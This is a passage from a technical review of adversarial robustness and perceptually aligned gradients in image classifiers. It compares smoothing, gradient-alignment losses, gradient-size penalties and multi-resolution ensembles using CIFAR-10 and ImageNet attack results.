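Averaging does not change the gradient of a linear classifier, however. The classifier with weights u + 3v has the same gradient at every point, so averaging over noisy copies gives u + 3v again, and the cosine remains 0.316. Averaging removes only the static that changes sign from one noisy copy to the next. Cohen and colleagues prove a corresponding result for robustness, that smoothing a two-class linear classifier gives back the same classifier, with a certified radius equal to the input's true distance from the boundary.

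SmoothGrad images of real networks keep some noise. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of it to samples with values outside the valid pixel range, a problem that grows with σ. At the σ of 0.5 that Kaur and colleagues used, a large share of the colour values in every noisy copy would fall outside that range. Training only on clean photographs doesn't prepare a network for such images, whereas the base network of a smoothed classifier has been trained on them.

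Kaur and colleagues used an ordinary network only as an unsmoothed baseline, with σ = 0. Running their 300-step procedure on an ordinary network with 20 noisy copies per step would test whether averaging alone could have produced their pictures. The theorem would apply to the smoothed version of this network, so small perturbations could not change an answer backed by a large enough majority of noisy copies. But many of those answers would probably be wrong at σ = 0.5, which would make its robust accuracy low. Recognizable objects in its pictures would therefore suggest that the alignment came from averaging, not robust accuracy.

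### Training on noise without averaging

Training on noisy inputs reduces the sensitivity to static that averaging leaves behind. Suppose training minimizes the squared difference between the classifier's output w·x and the correct value. Adding Gaussian noise to x raises the average loss by σ²‖w‖². For weights u + kv, the increase is σ²(1 + k²). Since k doesn't affect the output on clean data, the loss is lowest at k = 0. At σ = 0.5, k = 3 adds 2.25 to the loss compared with k = 0. The small ripple 0.05 sin(100 v·x) adds only about 0.001, because it never changes the output by more than 0.05. Training on noise therefore strongly penalizes steady sensitivity to static but barely penalizes fine ripples, which averaging removes.

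If trained networks contain both kinds of static, noise in training and noise in the averaging should each help, and combining them should help most. Smilkov and colleagues found this pattern when they varied the two separately, on a network for MNIST digits and on Inception, a network for ordinary photographs. Noise in training made the single, unaveraged gradient cleaner, averaging made the gradient of a normally trained network cleaner, and the two together gave the most coherent pictures. This is the most direct separation of the two effects, but it is limited as evidence about the classifiers of Kaur and colleagues. Smilkov and colleagues showed gradient pictures for only a few images, and they did not measure robustness or follow the gradient over many steps toward a target class.

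Srinivas and colleagues measured the effect of training on noisy images alone, which is one of the methods they call randomized smoothing. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at a range of noise levels and examined plain input gradients, without averaging over noisy copies. As the training noise increased, the similarity between these gradients and the score rose, peaked at an intermediate noise level, and then fell as accuracy dropped. The pattern held across ten random seeds. Alignment in the single-gradient sense therefore does not require averaging at test time.

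One reason for caution is that on CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues summed the gradients of all ten logits, and that sum can change without any change in the probabilities. They report the same qualitative result for the logit of the predicted class, which partly shares this problem. Another reason is that they tested these networks against random perturbations, not attacks. A network that trains on noise but does not average at test time has no certificate, so we can conclude little about its adversarial robustness from its alignment until it is tested against attacks.

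*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) argues that training against L∞ perturbations in effect penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. This favours gradients that are near zero at most pixels, which would make the remaining pixels stand out. The linear calculation for noise training gives a similar penalty, with squared weights in place of absolute values. Both kinds of training penalize sensitivity everywhere, and the gradient keeps the directions that the classifier needs to fit the data. Whether those directions look meaningful to a person depends on the data.

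### Whether training on noise teaches the score

A more ambitious explanation is that training with noise makes a classifier learn something about the distribution of images, as a diffusion model does. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) offers a theorem to this effect and cites the pictures of Kaur and colleagues as matching it.

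Let s = σ² be the variance of the training noise, and let R(s) be the average cross-entropy loss on the noisy images. As s grows, the noisy images of class k spread out through pixel space the way heat spreads through a solid, so their density pₛ(x | k) obeys the heat equation:

∂pₛ/∂s = ½ ∇²pₛ

where ∇² adds up the second derivatives over all colour values. Inserting this into the derivative of the loss and integrating by parts gives

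dR/ds = ½ E[ ∇ₓ log p_θ(k | x) · ∇ₓ log pₛ(x | k) ]

The first factor in the inner product is the input gradient of the model's log-probability for the correct class, and the second is the score of that class. For a small variance, training with noise is approximately ordinary training plus s times this inner product. The theorem thus connects the classifier's gradient with the score, even though the classifier was not trained to generate data.

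The sign makes it hard to use the theorem to explain the pictures. Training lowers the loss, so it favours a negative inner product and pushes the model's gradient toward the opposite of the score, as Pang and colleagues state. But the opposite of the score for "dog" points away from probable dog images, whereas following the gradient for "dog" in the experiments made images more dog-like.

A second integration by parts helps to show what the term rewards:

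dR/ds = ½ E[∇²L], with L = −log p_θ(k | x)

The inner product therefore measures the average curvature of the loss. If the model's gradient were the same at every image of a class, the inner product would be exactly zero whatever the gradient's direction, because the score averages to zero over its class. This would be true whether the gradient looked like static or like a dog. The theorem does show that noise training discourages curvature, much like the curvature penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, and so makes the classifier more nearly linear around the data. Pang and colleagues do not present their explanation as conclusive.

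A different argument leads to the score with the right sign. Suppose the base network reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy on noisy images. It then outputs the true probability that a noisy image x came from class k, so the earlier formula from Bayes' rule applies: its gradient is the class score minus the overall score, here for noisy images. When one writes both scores in terms of denoisers, x cancels:

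∇ₓ log p_σ(k | x) = (D_k(x, σ) − D(x, σ)) / σ²

Here D is the best possible denoiser, and D_k is the best possible when the denoiser is also given the class. *Classification-Denoising Networks* (2024) interprets classifier gradients on noisy images in terms of these two denoisers. For the class "dog", the gradient points from the best guess at the clean image to the best guess given that the image shows a dog. The gradient therefore contains the changes needed to make the picture one of a dog, and the large-ε test displays these changes.

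This account would also fit what Kaur and colleagues saw when they varied σ. Under light noise, the layout of the original photograph remains visible, so the two guesses can differ only in details. Under heavy noise, the layout is uncertain, and knowing the class can change the guess about the whole object. The account also suggests why ordinary networks behave differently. The gradient on clean images is the limit of the formula as σ goes to zero. Both the difference between the guesses and the σ² dividing it shrink in this limit, which *Classification-Denoising Networks* notes may be unstable.

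The argument requires the network's gradients, as well as its probabilities, to be close to the ideal classifier's, but a low training loss ensures only that the probabilities are close. The rippled function differs from u·x by at most 0.05 everywhere, yet its gradient at x = u consists mostly of static. Averaging would remove such ripples from a noise-trained network, which is a reason to expect the full smoothed classifier to match the formula more closely than its base network does. *Denoising Likelihood Score Matching for Conditional Score-based Data Generation* (2022) instead adds a loss during training that pushes the classifier's gradient on noisy images toward its true value.

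## Training gradients to look right, and the robustness that follows

Adversarial training and smoothing both aim at robustness and produce aligned gradients as a side effect. Testing whether alignment itself contributes to robustness requires producing it some other way and then attacking the resulting network. Ganz and colleagues did this by training networks on ordinary photographs with an extra loss term that favors input gradients that point in a chosen direction.

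### The loss and its four targets

For an image x with label k, the loss is

L = −log pₖ + λ Σⱼ [1 − cos(∇ₓzⱼ(x), g(x, j))]

The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The sum runs over all classes j, and g(x, j) is the target image that the gradient of logit j at x should resemble. Each bracket is 0 if the gradient and the target point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions. The weight λ balances the two terms. Multiplying a gradient by a positive number leaves the cosine unchanged, so the extra term constrains only the gradient's direction, not its length.

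Because the sum covers every class, a network can't match the ten different targets just by adding the same function of the image to every logit, which would leave its answers unchanged. It also has to change the differences between the logits.

Nobody knows the correct targets, so Ganz and colleagues tried four substitutes. Three use a template rⱼ, an image that stands for class j, and set g(x, j) = rⱼ − x, which points from the current image to the template. The "one image" target uses one arbitrary training image per class as the template. The "class mean" target uses the average of all training images in the class. The "nearest neighbour" target uses the image of class j closest to x in L2 distance, from a limited sample.

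The fourth, score-based target is the class score minus the overall score, which by the earlier formula from Bayes' rule is the gradient of a perfect classifier's log-probability. Ganz and colleagues obtained both scores from one diffusion model, trained with an additional label that means "no class given". Because a diffusion model's scores apply to noisy images and the classifier works on clean ones, they assumed that at a suitable noise level the noisy and clean images have about the same class probabilities. The noise level has to be a compromise, because under light noise the two scores are almost identical and their difference shows nothing recognizable, while under heavy noise the difference has little to do with the image. At a medium level, the target for "horse" shows horse features placed on the object in the photograph, whereas the three template targets look like double exposures.

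### How well the networks resisted attack

Ganz and colleagues first ran the large-ε test. When they pushed images toward a target class, features of that class appeared with the newly trained networks but not with ordinary ones. This is notable because the extra loss term applies only at the training images, and the test moves far from them. They then attacked the networks with AutoAttack. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images classified correctly by a ResNet-18 and by a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

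| Training | ResNet-18, clean | L2, ε = 0.5 | L∞, ε = 8/255 | Transformer, clean | L2, ε = 0.5 | L∞, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 80.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| One image | 79.5 | 46.6 | 13.5 | 78.1 | 15.5 | 0.2 |
| Class mean | 81.4 | 47.3 | 11.2 | 79.0 | 13.7 | 0.2 |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.7 | 42.1 | 7.5 | 79.0 | 13.9 | 0.2 |
| Score-based | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 | 85.8 | 61.0 | 22.1 |
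| Adversarial, L2 | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 | 72.8 | 43.0 | 8.1 |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 | 62.2 | 42.8 | 24.6 |

The ordinary ResNet-18 misclassified every image under attack, and training with any of the four targets raised its accuracy substantially. With the score-based target, the network came within about five points of L2 adversarial training under L2 attacks. Under L∞ attacks, it did better than L2 adversarial training but much worse than L∞ adversarial training. Its accuracy on clean images fell by fifteen points, more than with either form of adversarial training.

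All four targets worked better against L2 attacks than against L∞ attacks. Ganz and colleagues suspect this is because the cosine is a Euclidean measure. The L∞ attacks also allow larger perturbations. An L∞ perturbation of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image can have an L2 norm of up to 8/255 × √3072 = 1.74, 3.5 times the L2 radius of 0.5. The network with L2 adversarial training shows a similar drop from L2 to L∞ attacks.

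On the transformer, the score-based target gave the best clean accuracy and beat L2 adversarial training by 18 points under L2 attack. Ganz and colleagues think the extra term acts as a regularizer, which a flexible network needs on a small dataset. The template targets produced transformers that withstood almost no L∞ attacks, even though their gradients looked more aligned to Ganz and colleagues than those of the standard transformer.

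The largest advantage over adversarial training was on STL, a set of 96-by-96-pixel photographs with only 5,000 training images. Under attacks of 0.5 in L2 and 4/255 in L∞, the score-based ResNet-18 kept 66.0% and 43.5% accuracy, and the class-mean version kept 58.9% and 33.7%. The better of the two adversarially trained networks kept 46.3% and 28.3%, and its gradients were only minimally aligned. Adversarial training is known to need a lot of data, so it is a weak baseline here. On CIFAR-100, with 100 classes, the score-based target gave 29.3% and 8.2% accuracy at the CIFAR-10 attack sizes, about the same as L2 adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes, it gave 25.2% and 5.5%.

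A network trained without attacks is not tuned to a particular threat model. When Ganz and colleagues doubled the L2 radius to 1 on CIFAR-10, the score-based ResNet-18 kept 30.4% accuracy, compared with 18.8% for the network adversarially trained at radius 0.5. They acknowledge that adversarial training at radius 1 would do better at that radius but would greatly reduce clean accuracy. When they doubled the L∞ limit to 16/255, the score-based network kept 1.9% accuracy, compared with 8.0% for the L∞ adversarially trained network.

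They also varied λ. At larger values, the images from the large-ε test looked more like the target class and the networks became more robust, as one would expect if alignment contributes to robustness. But this result does not isolate the effect of alignment, because a larger λ also reduces the relative weight of the cross-entropy and may change the size and curvature of the gradients as well as their direction.

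Adding the alignment term to adversarial training brought smaller gains. With L2 adversarial training, accuracy rose from 60.8% to 61.7% under L2 attack and from 19.6% to 23.5% under L∞ attack, while clean accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that also penalizes differences between predictions for clean and attacked images, a larger network's accuracy rose from 57.4% to 62.7% under L2 attack and from 43.5% to 45.8% under L∞ attack, and its clean accuracy rose by 1.6 points. An adversarially trained network already has aligned gradients, so the gains suggest either that more alignment still helps or that the target contributes something besides alignment.

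All these figures come from Ganz and colleagues' own AutoAttack runs. Masking as simple as that in the earlier function g is unlikely to withstand all four of AutoAttack's attacks and account for accuracies above 50%, although a loss that constrains the gradient only at the training images could in principle produce such masking.

### Template matching

To see where the robustness could come from, it helps to ask what kind of function has the gradients that the template targets prescribe. The vector r − x is exactly the gradient of −½‖x − r‖². A network that matched these targets everywhere, in length as well as direction, would therefore have the logits

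zⱼ(x) = −½‖x − rⱼ‖² + bⱼ

with a constant bⱼ for each class. If the constants are equal, the network picks the class whose template is closest to the image, pixel by pixel. This classifier is linear, because ‖x‖² cancels when one compares two classes:

zₖ − zⱼ = (rₖ − rⱼ)·x + constant

The boundary between classes k and j is flat and lies halfway between their templates. An image of class k is at a distance of

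(‖x − rⱼ‖² − ‖x − rₖ‖²) / (2‖rₖ − rⱼ‖)

from it. Suppose that two templates are 10 apart and that an image is at distance 9 from its own template and 10 from the other. The boundary is then (100 − 81)/20 = 0.95 away, almost twice the L2 radius of 0.5.

The formula contains only distances, so abstract patterns at the same distances from the images and from one another would give the same margins as photographs of trucks and horses. The margins are wide because the classifier is insensitive to every direction perpendicular to rₖ − rⱼ. In the earlier linear model, with weights u + kv, this corresponds to setting the sensitivity k to zero.

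A two-dimensional experiment by Ganz and colleagues shows the same effect. They placed clusters from two classes alternately along a straight line, about 45 apart, and trained a small network with and without the nearest-neighbour target. Both versions classified every test point correctly. Because all the points lie on the line, the direction to the nearest neighbour from either class always runs along it, so the targets taught the network not to react to movements away from the line. PGD with a radius of 15 reduced accuracy to 0% for the standard network and 75.5% for the one trained with the targets.

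On real images, the networks can't be pure template matchers. Comparing pixels with one arbitrary photograph per class would misclassify most of CIFAR-10, yet the one-image ResNet-18 classified 79.5% of clean images correctly. Since the extra term applies only at the training images, a network can use learned features to set the level of each logit at an image and behave like a template matcher only for small changes δ around it. If the gradients of the different logits have about the same scale c, the gap between two logits changes by

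c (rₖ − rⱼ)·δ

An attacker then gains nothing by adding noise and must move the image toward the rival template. The distance to the boundary is roughly the logit gap divided by c‖rₖ − rⱼ‖. The cosine term does not fix c, so it does not guarantee robustness, but it removes the directions in which small changes would fool an ordinary network.

The ranking of the template targets on ResNet-18 fits this account. An average over 5,000 images contains much more information about a class than one arbitrary photograph, but the two gave almost the same robustness. The nearest neighbour, which is chosen to suit the image, did worst. If robustness depended mainly on how meaningful the target is, the arbitrary photograph should have done worst.

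Template matching also offers a simple explanation of the large-ε results for these networks. If a network's "truck" gradient is trained to point from every image toward one photograph of a truck, following that gradient will tend to blend parts of the photograph into the image. Viewers will recognize truck features, but those features may come from the photograph rather than from anything the network learned about trucks in general.

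One way to test whether meaning matters, which Ganz and colleagues did not try, would be to use a fixed pattern of static as the template for each class. The distance formula alone suggests that this could work, but photographs barely differ from one another along any given direction of static. A network that was sensitive only to such directions near each photograph would need its output to change sharply between photographs to tell them apart, and attackers exploit sharp changes. Photographs do vary along the direction from one photograph to another, even if that difference has more to do with background and lighting than with the object. Photographic templates might therefore work better than static even if the network has learned nothing about the objects in them.

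### The score-based target as an adaptive template

The score-based target belongs to the same family. As before, let Dₖ(x, σ) be the best guess at the clean image behind x, given that it belongs to class k. The class score is (Dₖ − x)/σ², which has the form of a template minus the image. If a class consisted of a finite set of images xᵢ, the best guess would be a weighted average of them:

Dₖ(x, σ) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

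Dₖ approaches the class mean as σ grows, because the weights become equal, and the nearest neighbour as σ shrinks, because the closest image gets all the weight. If the class has only one image, Dₖ is that image at every noise level. Apart from their length, the three template targets are therefore class scores under very crude models of the data.

Subtracting the overall score turns Dₖ − x into Dₖ − D, where D is the best guess without knowing the class. D is the same for every class, so it cancels when we compare two classes, just as x does for the template targets. In both cases, the gap between two logits should change along the difference between two templates.

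Unlike an average of training images, a trained diffusion model's guess for "horse" can keep the pose, lighting and background of the photograph and change mainly the parts that depend on the animal. The difference between its guesses for two classes then contains less detail that is irrelevant to the class, which is a plausible reason for the higher robustness. The score-based target beat the best template target by 8 points in L2 and 10 in L∞ on ResNet-18, and by 46 points in L2 on the transformer. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because Ganz and colleagues chose λ separately for each target, using 1.5 for the score-based ResNet-18 and 0.2 for the template versions.

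### Whether the target smuggles in robust training

The experiment can answer the causal question only if its procedure is not a form of robust training, and Ganz and colleagues argue that it isn't. The classifier trains on the original images, apart from the usual random crops and flips, and never on images with noise or adversarial perturbations. The loss does not include a penalty on the size of the gradient, because earlier researchers had shown that such a penalty increases robustness. None of the target gradients come from a robust classifier. Ganz and colleagues rejected that option because a network that imitates a robust teacher could get its robustness from the teacher's adversarial training, which would make the argument circular.

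The template targets fully satisfy these conditions, since computing a class mean involves no noise and no other network. The score-based target is less clear-cut because it is the gradient of the ideal classifier of noisy images, which noise training in randomized smoothing also tries to approximate. Ganz and colleagues kept noise out of the classifier's training set, but it still enters through the diffusion model.

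The resemblance may go further if the targets come from randomly noised copies x + η and the network learns roughly their average. As with SmoothGrad, this average is the gradient of a smoothed classifier, here one that averages log-probabilities instead of votes. The certificate for smoothed classifiers does not carry over, because the network matches only the direction of this gradient and only near the training images. But training on these targets would still give the network some of the effect of smoothing. In a related case, *DiffAug* (2023) adds noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model and classifies the result. This improved robustness and also produced aligned gradients. *DiffAug* presents the finding as further evidence that the two properties occur together, but it is equally consistent with noise and denoising producing both.

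How much this matters depends on the network. On ResNet-18, the class-mean target alone gave 47.3% robust accuracy in L2, compared with 55.4% for the score-based target, so most of the robustness did not require a diffusion model. On the transformer, the figures were 13.7% and 61.0%, so nearly all of the robustness depended on the score-based target. One could settle the matter for the transformer by training it on images with the same noise level but without the cosine term, then attacking it in the same way.

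The diffusion model also complicates the comparison with adversarial training, because it is an additional large network that has learned the distribution of the images, and only the score-based classifiers had access to it. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), adversarial training on large numbers of images generated by a diffusion model is arguably the most effective approach to robust classification so far. Comparing against that method would be fairer, especially on STL, where a lack of images hurt adversarial training. The 2026 paper also uses the diffusion model's internal representations as an extra training signal alongside adversarial training.

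Other papers that need aligned gradients as a tool have also stayed with adversarial training. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* uses it despite citing Ganz and colleagues. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* uses it on the reasoning that the attack depends on the network's gradients, which keeps them from being arbitrary.

### Targets from a robust teacher

Noack and colleagues had taken the route that Ganz and colleagues rejected as circular. They first trained a teacher network adversarially and computed SmoothGrad pictures from it, setting small values to zero. They then trained a new network on clean images with the loss

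L = −log pₖ − λ_d cos(∇ₓzₖ, I(x)) + λ_m‖∇ₓzₖ‖

where I(x) is the teacher's picture for the image. The second term rewards the right direction, and the third penalizes the length of the gradient. Both apply only to the logit of the correct class.

A CIFAR-10 experiment with a teacher trained at an L2 radius of 80/255 compared several versions that all had a clean accuracy of about 85%. Under a 40-step PGD attack at 8/255 in the L∞ norm, the network with SmoothGrad targets from the robust teacher kept 14.3% accuracy, and one with the teacher's plain gradients as targets kept 8.2%. Accuracy was 1.9% with completely shuffled targets, 1.8% with SmoothGrad targets from an ordinary network, and 2.5% with a penalty on the size of all the logit gradients and no target. The teacher kept 25.4%.

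Meaningful targets helped less on MNIST. Under an L∞ attack of size 0.2, the standard network had 9.3% accuracy, the one with shuffled targets 54.4%, and the one with SmoothGrad targets from the robust teacher 66.9%. More than three quarters of the improvement therefore occurred even with shuffled targets, which contain no recognizable pattern, presumably because of the penalty on gradient size. Meaningful targets added the remaining 12.5 points.

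The shuffled targets are a useful but imperfect control. As Noack and colleagues shuffled more pixels, the network became less able to match its gradients to the targets. At full shuffling, the experiment is therefore closer to comparing a target with no target than to comparing a meaningful target with a meaningless one. A better control would use a meaningless pattern that the network could learn.

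Noack and colleagues argue that their networks do more than copy the teacher's robustness. Their evidence is that SmoothGrad targets usually worked better than plain gradients, and that under one strong MNIST attack the student kept 41.2% accuracy while the teacher kept only 32.1%. The SmoothGrad result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a SmoothGrad target is the gradient of a smoothed and probably more robust version of the teacher, so a student that only copied its teacher would also do better with it. Noack and colleagues also evaluated their networks only with PGD, so their robust accuracies may be too high.

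### A network that passed PGD and failed AutoAttack

Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, show how much the choice of attack can matter. They trained a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish photographs from pictures of the classifier's loss gradient, rather than using a fixed target. A small additional layer first adjusted the gradient pictures to the colour range of photographs. The classifier's loss was lower when the discriminator mistook these pictures for photographs. Generative adversarial networks are trained in the same way, but with a generated image in place of the classifier's gradient.

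The theoretical argument for the method was incomplete. In the ideal case, the gradient picture exactly matches the input image, which maximizes Etmann and colleagues' alignment measure. But their bound allows strong alignment even when the input is close to the decision boundary.

On CIFAR-10, the gradient pictures looked more like the photographs than a standard network's did. Chan and colleagues reported 67.2% accuracy under a single-step attack at 8/255, and 50.0%, 27.6% and 15.5% under PGD with 5, 10 and 20 steps. The standard network scored 0% under all three PGD attacks. The new method also added uniform random noise to the training images, and a network trained with only that noise scored 7.5% under 20 steps, so noise alone could explain about half of the 15.5%.

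Chan and colleagues tested for gradient masking by attacking their network with adversarial examples computed on an adversarially trained one. Because the network classified 76.7% of these correctly, far more than under direct attack, they concluded that its robustness did not rely on masking. The test shows that the direct attack worked better than the transferred one, but not that it was close to the best possible attack. Accuracy was still falling steeply as the number of attack steps increased.

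Croce and Hein later attacked the same CIFAR-10 model and found a robust accuracy of 0.26%. Their version of PGD with the scale-independent loss alone reduced accuracy to 0.53%, while the random search left it at 71.43%. Gradients were therefore still the most effective way to attack the network, and the original attack had used them poorly. Chan and colleagues had made the gradients look more like photographs, but the network remained almost completely vulnerable within the threat model.

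Similar caution applies to Guesmi, Aswani and Shafique's *Exploring the Interplay of Interpretability and Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2024). To produce cleaner gradient pictures, they trained the network with random values in place of the pixels that had the smallest gradients, and penalized any change in its output. On MNIST, accuracy under a PGD attack of size 0.2 rose from 16.4% to 49.1%, which contradicts an earlier negative result. But all three of their attacks follow the gradient of the loss, so they could have missed errors, as Chan and colleagues' attacks did. The random replacement is also a kind of noise training, which could have increased robustness independently of any improvement in the gradients.

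### Direction and size

A small gradient limits how much an attack can raise the loss, whatever the gradient looks like. To first order, a perturbation of size ε can raise the loss by at most ε‖∇ₓL‖₂ under L2 and ε‖∇ₓL‖₁ under L∞, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024) shows that a loss with the matching penalty on gradient size is approximately an upper bound on the loss under attack. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) had already applied such a penalty in practice, in a second phase of training after the network had reached high accuracy.

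The gradient's direction and size are hard to separate, though Ganz and colleagues present their method as an alternative that controls direction and ignores size. In the linear model, turning the gradient from u + 3v to u shortens it from √10 to 1. A loss that rewards only direction can therefore reduce the gradient's size relative to the logit gap, and this ratio determines the distance to the boundary. Separating the two effects would require comparing networks with the same ratio but different gradient directions.

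Noack and colleagues found some evidence that a gradient's direction matters independently of its size. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained with a size penalty and no target had smaller gradients than networks whose penalty used targets from the robust teacher, but were less robust. Chan and colleagues also reported that a size penalty gave no protection on CIFAR-10 against PGD with 10 or more steps.

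*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) gives a reason to distrust such comparisons. It found that penalizing gradient size works poorly in networks with ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero, and well in networks with smooth units. Under an L∞ attack of 4/255 on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with the penalty kept 6.8% accuracy with ReLU and 30.0% with GeLU, a smooth alternative. Adversarial training gave 31.6% and 32.6% respectively, so the type of unit hardly affected it. In the earlier studies, the size penalty may have done worse than improving gradient direction because ReLU networks could not be trained properly with the penalty.

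A modern transformer with smooth units, trained with the size penalty, reached 51.6% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues checked this result for gradient masking. Doubling the number of attack steps lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points, and examples computed on the adversarially trained network were less effective than direct attacks. On CIFAR-10, the same penalty gave a ResNet-18 variant 39.6% accuracy under L∞ attacks of size 8/255 and 77.7% on clean images. Ganz and colleagues' score-based ResNet-18 had almost the same clean accuracy but 24.0% under attack. The training schedules differed, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used a penalty suited to L∞ attacks, but controlling gradient size without any target did no worse than controlling direction.

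The size penalty also produced aligned gradients, in the sense that a single gradient highlights the object's outlines. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the correlation between the log of the gradient's magnitude at each pixel and the log of the image's edge strength there. It was −0.44 for the standard transformer and +0.57 for both the adversarially trained one and the one with the size penalty. Training with the size penalty included no target image for the gradients to match. Small gradients can thus lead to both aligned gradients and robustness, which makes it harder to attribute the robustness to the alignment.

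To test the direction of gradients separately from their size, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the transformer to align its class gradients with a map of the image's edges, without penalizing gradient size. The transformer kept 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 60% of the accuracy adversarial training achieved. They take this as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness, and note that Ganz and colleagues had found only small benefits on Tiny ImageNet.

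The result supports a causal role for the gradient's direction, but the target contains no information about classes. For a given photograph, the edge map is the same whether the gradient belongs to "dog" or to "teapot". If class information were essential, this target should not have worked. *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also reports gains from using bounding boxes and outlines of the object as rough saliency maps, which mark where the object is but not how it differs from other classes. Finer maps led to more robust networks, so precise location seems to help.

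Using a single target for all classes also allows a shortcut that Ganz and colleagues' ten different targets prevented. A network could satisfy the loss by adding the same edge-sensitive function to every logit, which would not change its answers. The correlations are consistent with the edge-trained network making some use of this shortcut. Its class gradient had a correlation of 0.61 with the edges, but its loss gradient, which is unaffected by anything added equally to all logits, had a correlation of only 0.39. In the two more robust networks, the two correlations were nearly equal. Edge alignment might therefore achieve more than 35.0% if the loss applied to the differences between logits.

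Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried a version that used only the absolute value of the class gradient at each pixel. Training succeeded, and the saliency maps followed the edges of the photographs. But the gradient's sign flipped rapidly from one pixel to the next, which absolute values don't show, and the network was not robust.

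## Models with aligned gradients and little robustness

A network can gain readable gradients from adversarial training well before it gains much robustness. Aggarwal and colleagues showed this in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* by training the same kind of CIFAR-10 network against L∞ perturbations of different sizes. The table gives the percentage of test images each network classified correctly, first without an attack and then under 10 steps of PGD.

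| Perturbation in training | Clean | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.88 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1/255 | 90.95 | 34.33 | 4.53 |
| 2/255 | 90.88 | 50.76 | 14.41 |
| 4/255 | 89.79 | 61.28 | 27.30 |
| 8/255 | 87.25 | 73.99 | 47.37 |

The ordinary network's gradient looked like a noisy version of the photograph, while the gradients of all four adversarially trained networks lined up with the object. When an attack on these four networks could change each colour value by up to 32/255, the resulting images often resembled another class, with a cat turning into a dog or a truck into a car. The weakest of the four was as accurate on clean images as the ordinary network, but at 8/255 its accuracy was less than a tenth of the strongest network's. Aggarwal and colleagues printed only a few pictures and did not measure alignment, so they could have missed a gradual improvement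 in alignment from 1/255 to 8/255.

The scores at 8/255 also exaggerate the differences between the networks. By interpolation between the columns, accuracy falls to 50% at a radius of about 3/255 for the weakest network and about 7.6/255 for the strongest, so fooling the strongest typically takes a perturbation about two and a half times as large. The weakest network still classified 34.33% of images correctly at 4/255, four times the perturbation size used in its training, so it has some robustness, but not enough for the usual threat model.

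Weak adversarial training also produced the features most useful for other tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues trained networks on photographs of house numbers and tested them on handwritten digits. Accuracy was 54.0% for the ordinary network, 76.0% after adversarial training at 1/255, and 69.3% at 8/255. They also used the networks to estimate a box around the bird in photographs. The box was close enough to the true one in 60.4% of cases for the ordinary network, 77.9% for the most weakly trained one, and 69.9% for the most strongly trained one.

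### A defence with recognizable attacks

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed the "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis", which holds that a model will be robust if the attacks on it typically look interpretable to people. They built a classifier with interpretable attacks without using adversarial training.

The classifier first makes four copies of a CIFAR image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. It applies random noise, small shifts, and changes in contrast and colour to each copy, enlarges them to the same size, and processes them as a single input with twelve colour channels instead of three. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from the constant small movements of the human eye, which mean that it never sees exactly the same picture twice.

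The second part of the design combines predictions from many layers of the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack makes the final layer classify a dog as a car, the intermediate layers mostly still respond as they would to a dog. So they attached a small linear classifier to each layer and combined the results with a rule they call CrossMax. For each layer, the rule subtracts the highest logit from every logit, so that the top class scores zero. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest score across the layers from the score at every layer. Finally, it scores each class by its third-highest value across the layers.

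CrossMax is meant to stop one layer with a large error from deciding the outcome. Suppose one layer out of ten scores "car" 50 higher than "dog", and the other nine score "dog" 2 higher than "car". The mean would put "car" ahead by (50 − 18)/10 = 3.2. CrossMax instead uses each class's third-highest score, which is −2 for "car" and 0 for "dog", so the answer is "dog".

A combination of three such networks scored 71.9% on CIFAR-10 and 48.2% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. The best adversarially trained models at the time scored 73.7% and 42.7%.

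Starting from a plain grey image, Fort and Lakshminarayanan took 400 gradient steps toward a CIFAR-100 class and obtained recognizable objects. They printed four examples for each of the 100 classes to avoid showing only the best results. Starting from photographs, the same method split a pear into two apples and turned a white cloud into the snow on a mountain. With an ordinary network it produced noise, and with the best adversarially trained one it produced only suggestive patterns. They say the pictures came from the multi-resolution ResNet-152, and mention the full ensemble only for a separate set of attacked images. The multi-resolution network alone scored 25.0% on CIFAR-100, so the best pictures and the highest robustness figures may come from different classifiers.

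Parts of the design favour readable gradients whether or not the classifier is robust. If downscaling averages neighbouring pixels, each pixel of the 4-by-4 copy depends on an 8-by-8 block of the original, so the gradient through this copy consists of broad patches instead of pixel-level static. The classifier is also trained on noisy images, and the synthesis adds fresh noise at every step. This combination gave smoothed classifiers their aligned gradients. Fort and Lakshminarayanan produced recognizable images even with ordinary CLIP models, which match pictures with captions, by building the perturbation from several resolutions.

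### Why the first measurement was too high

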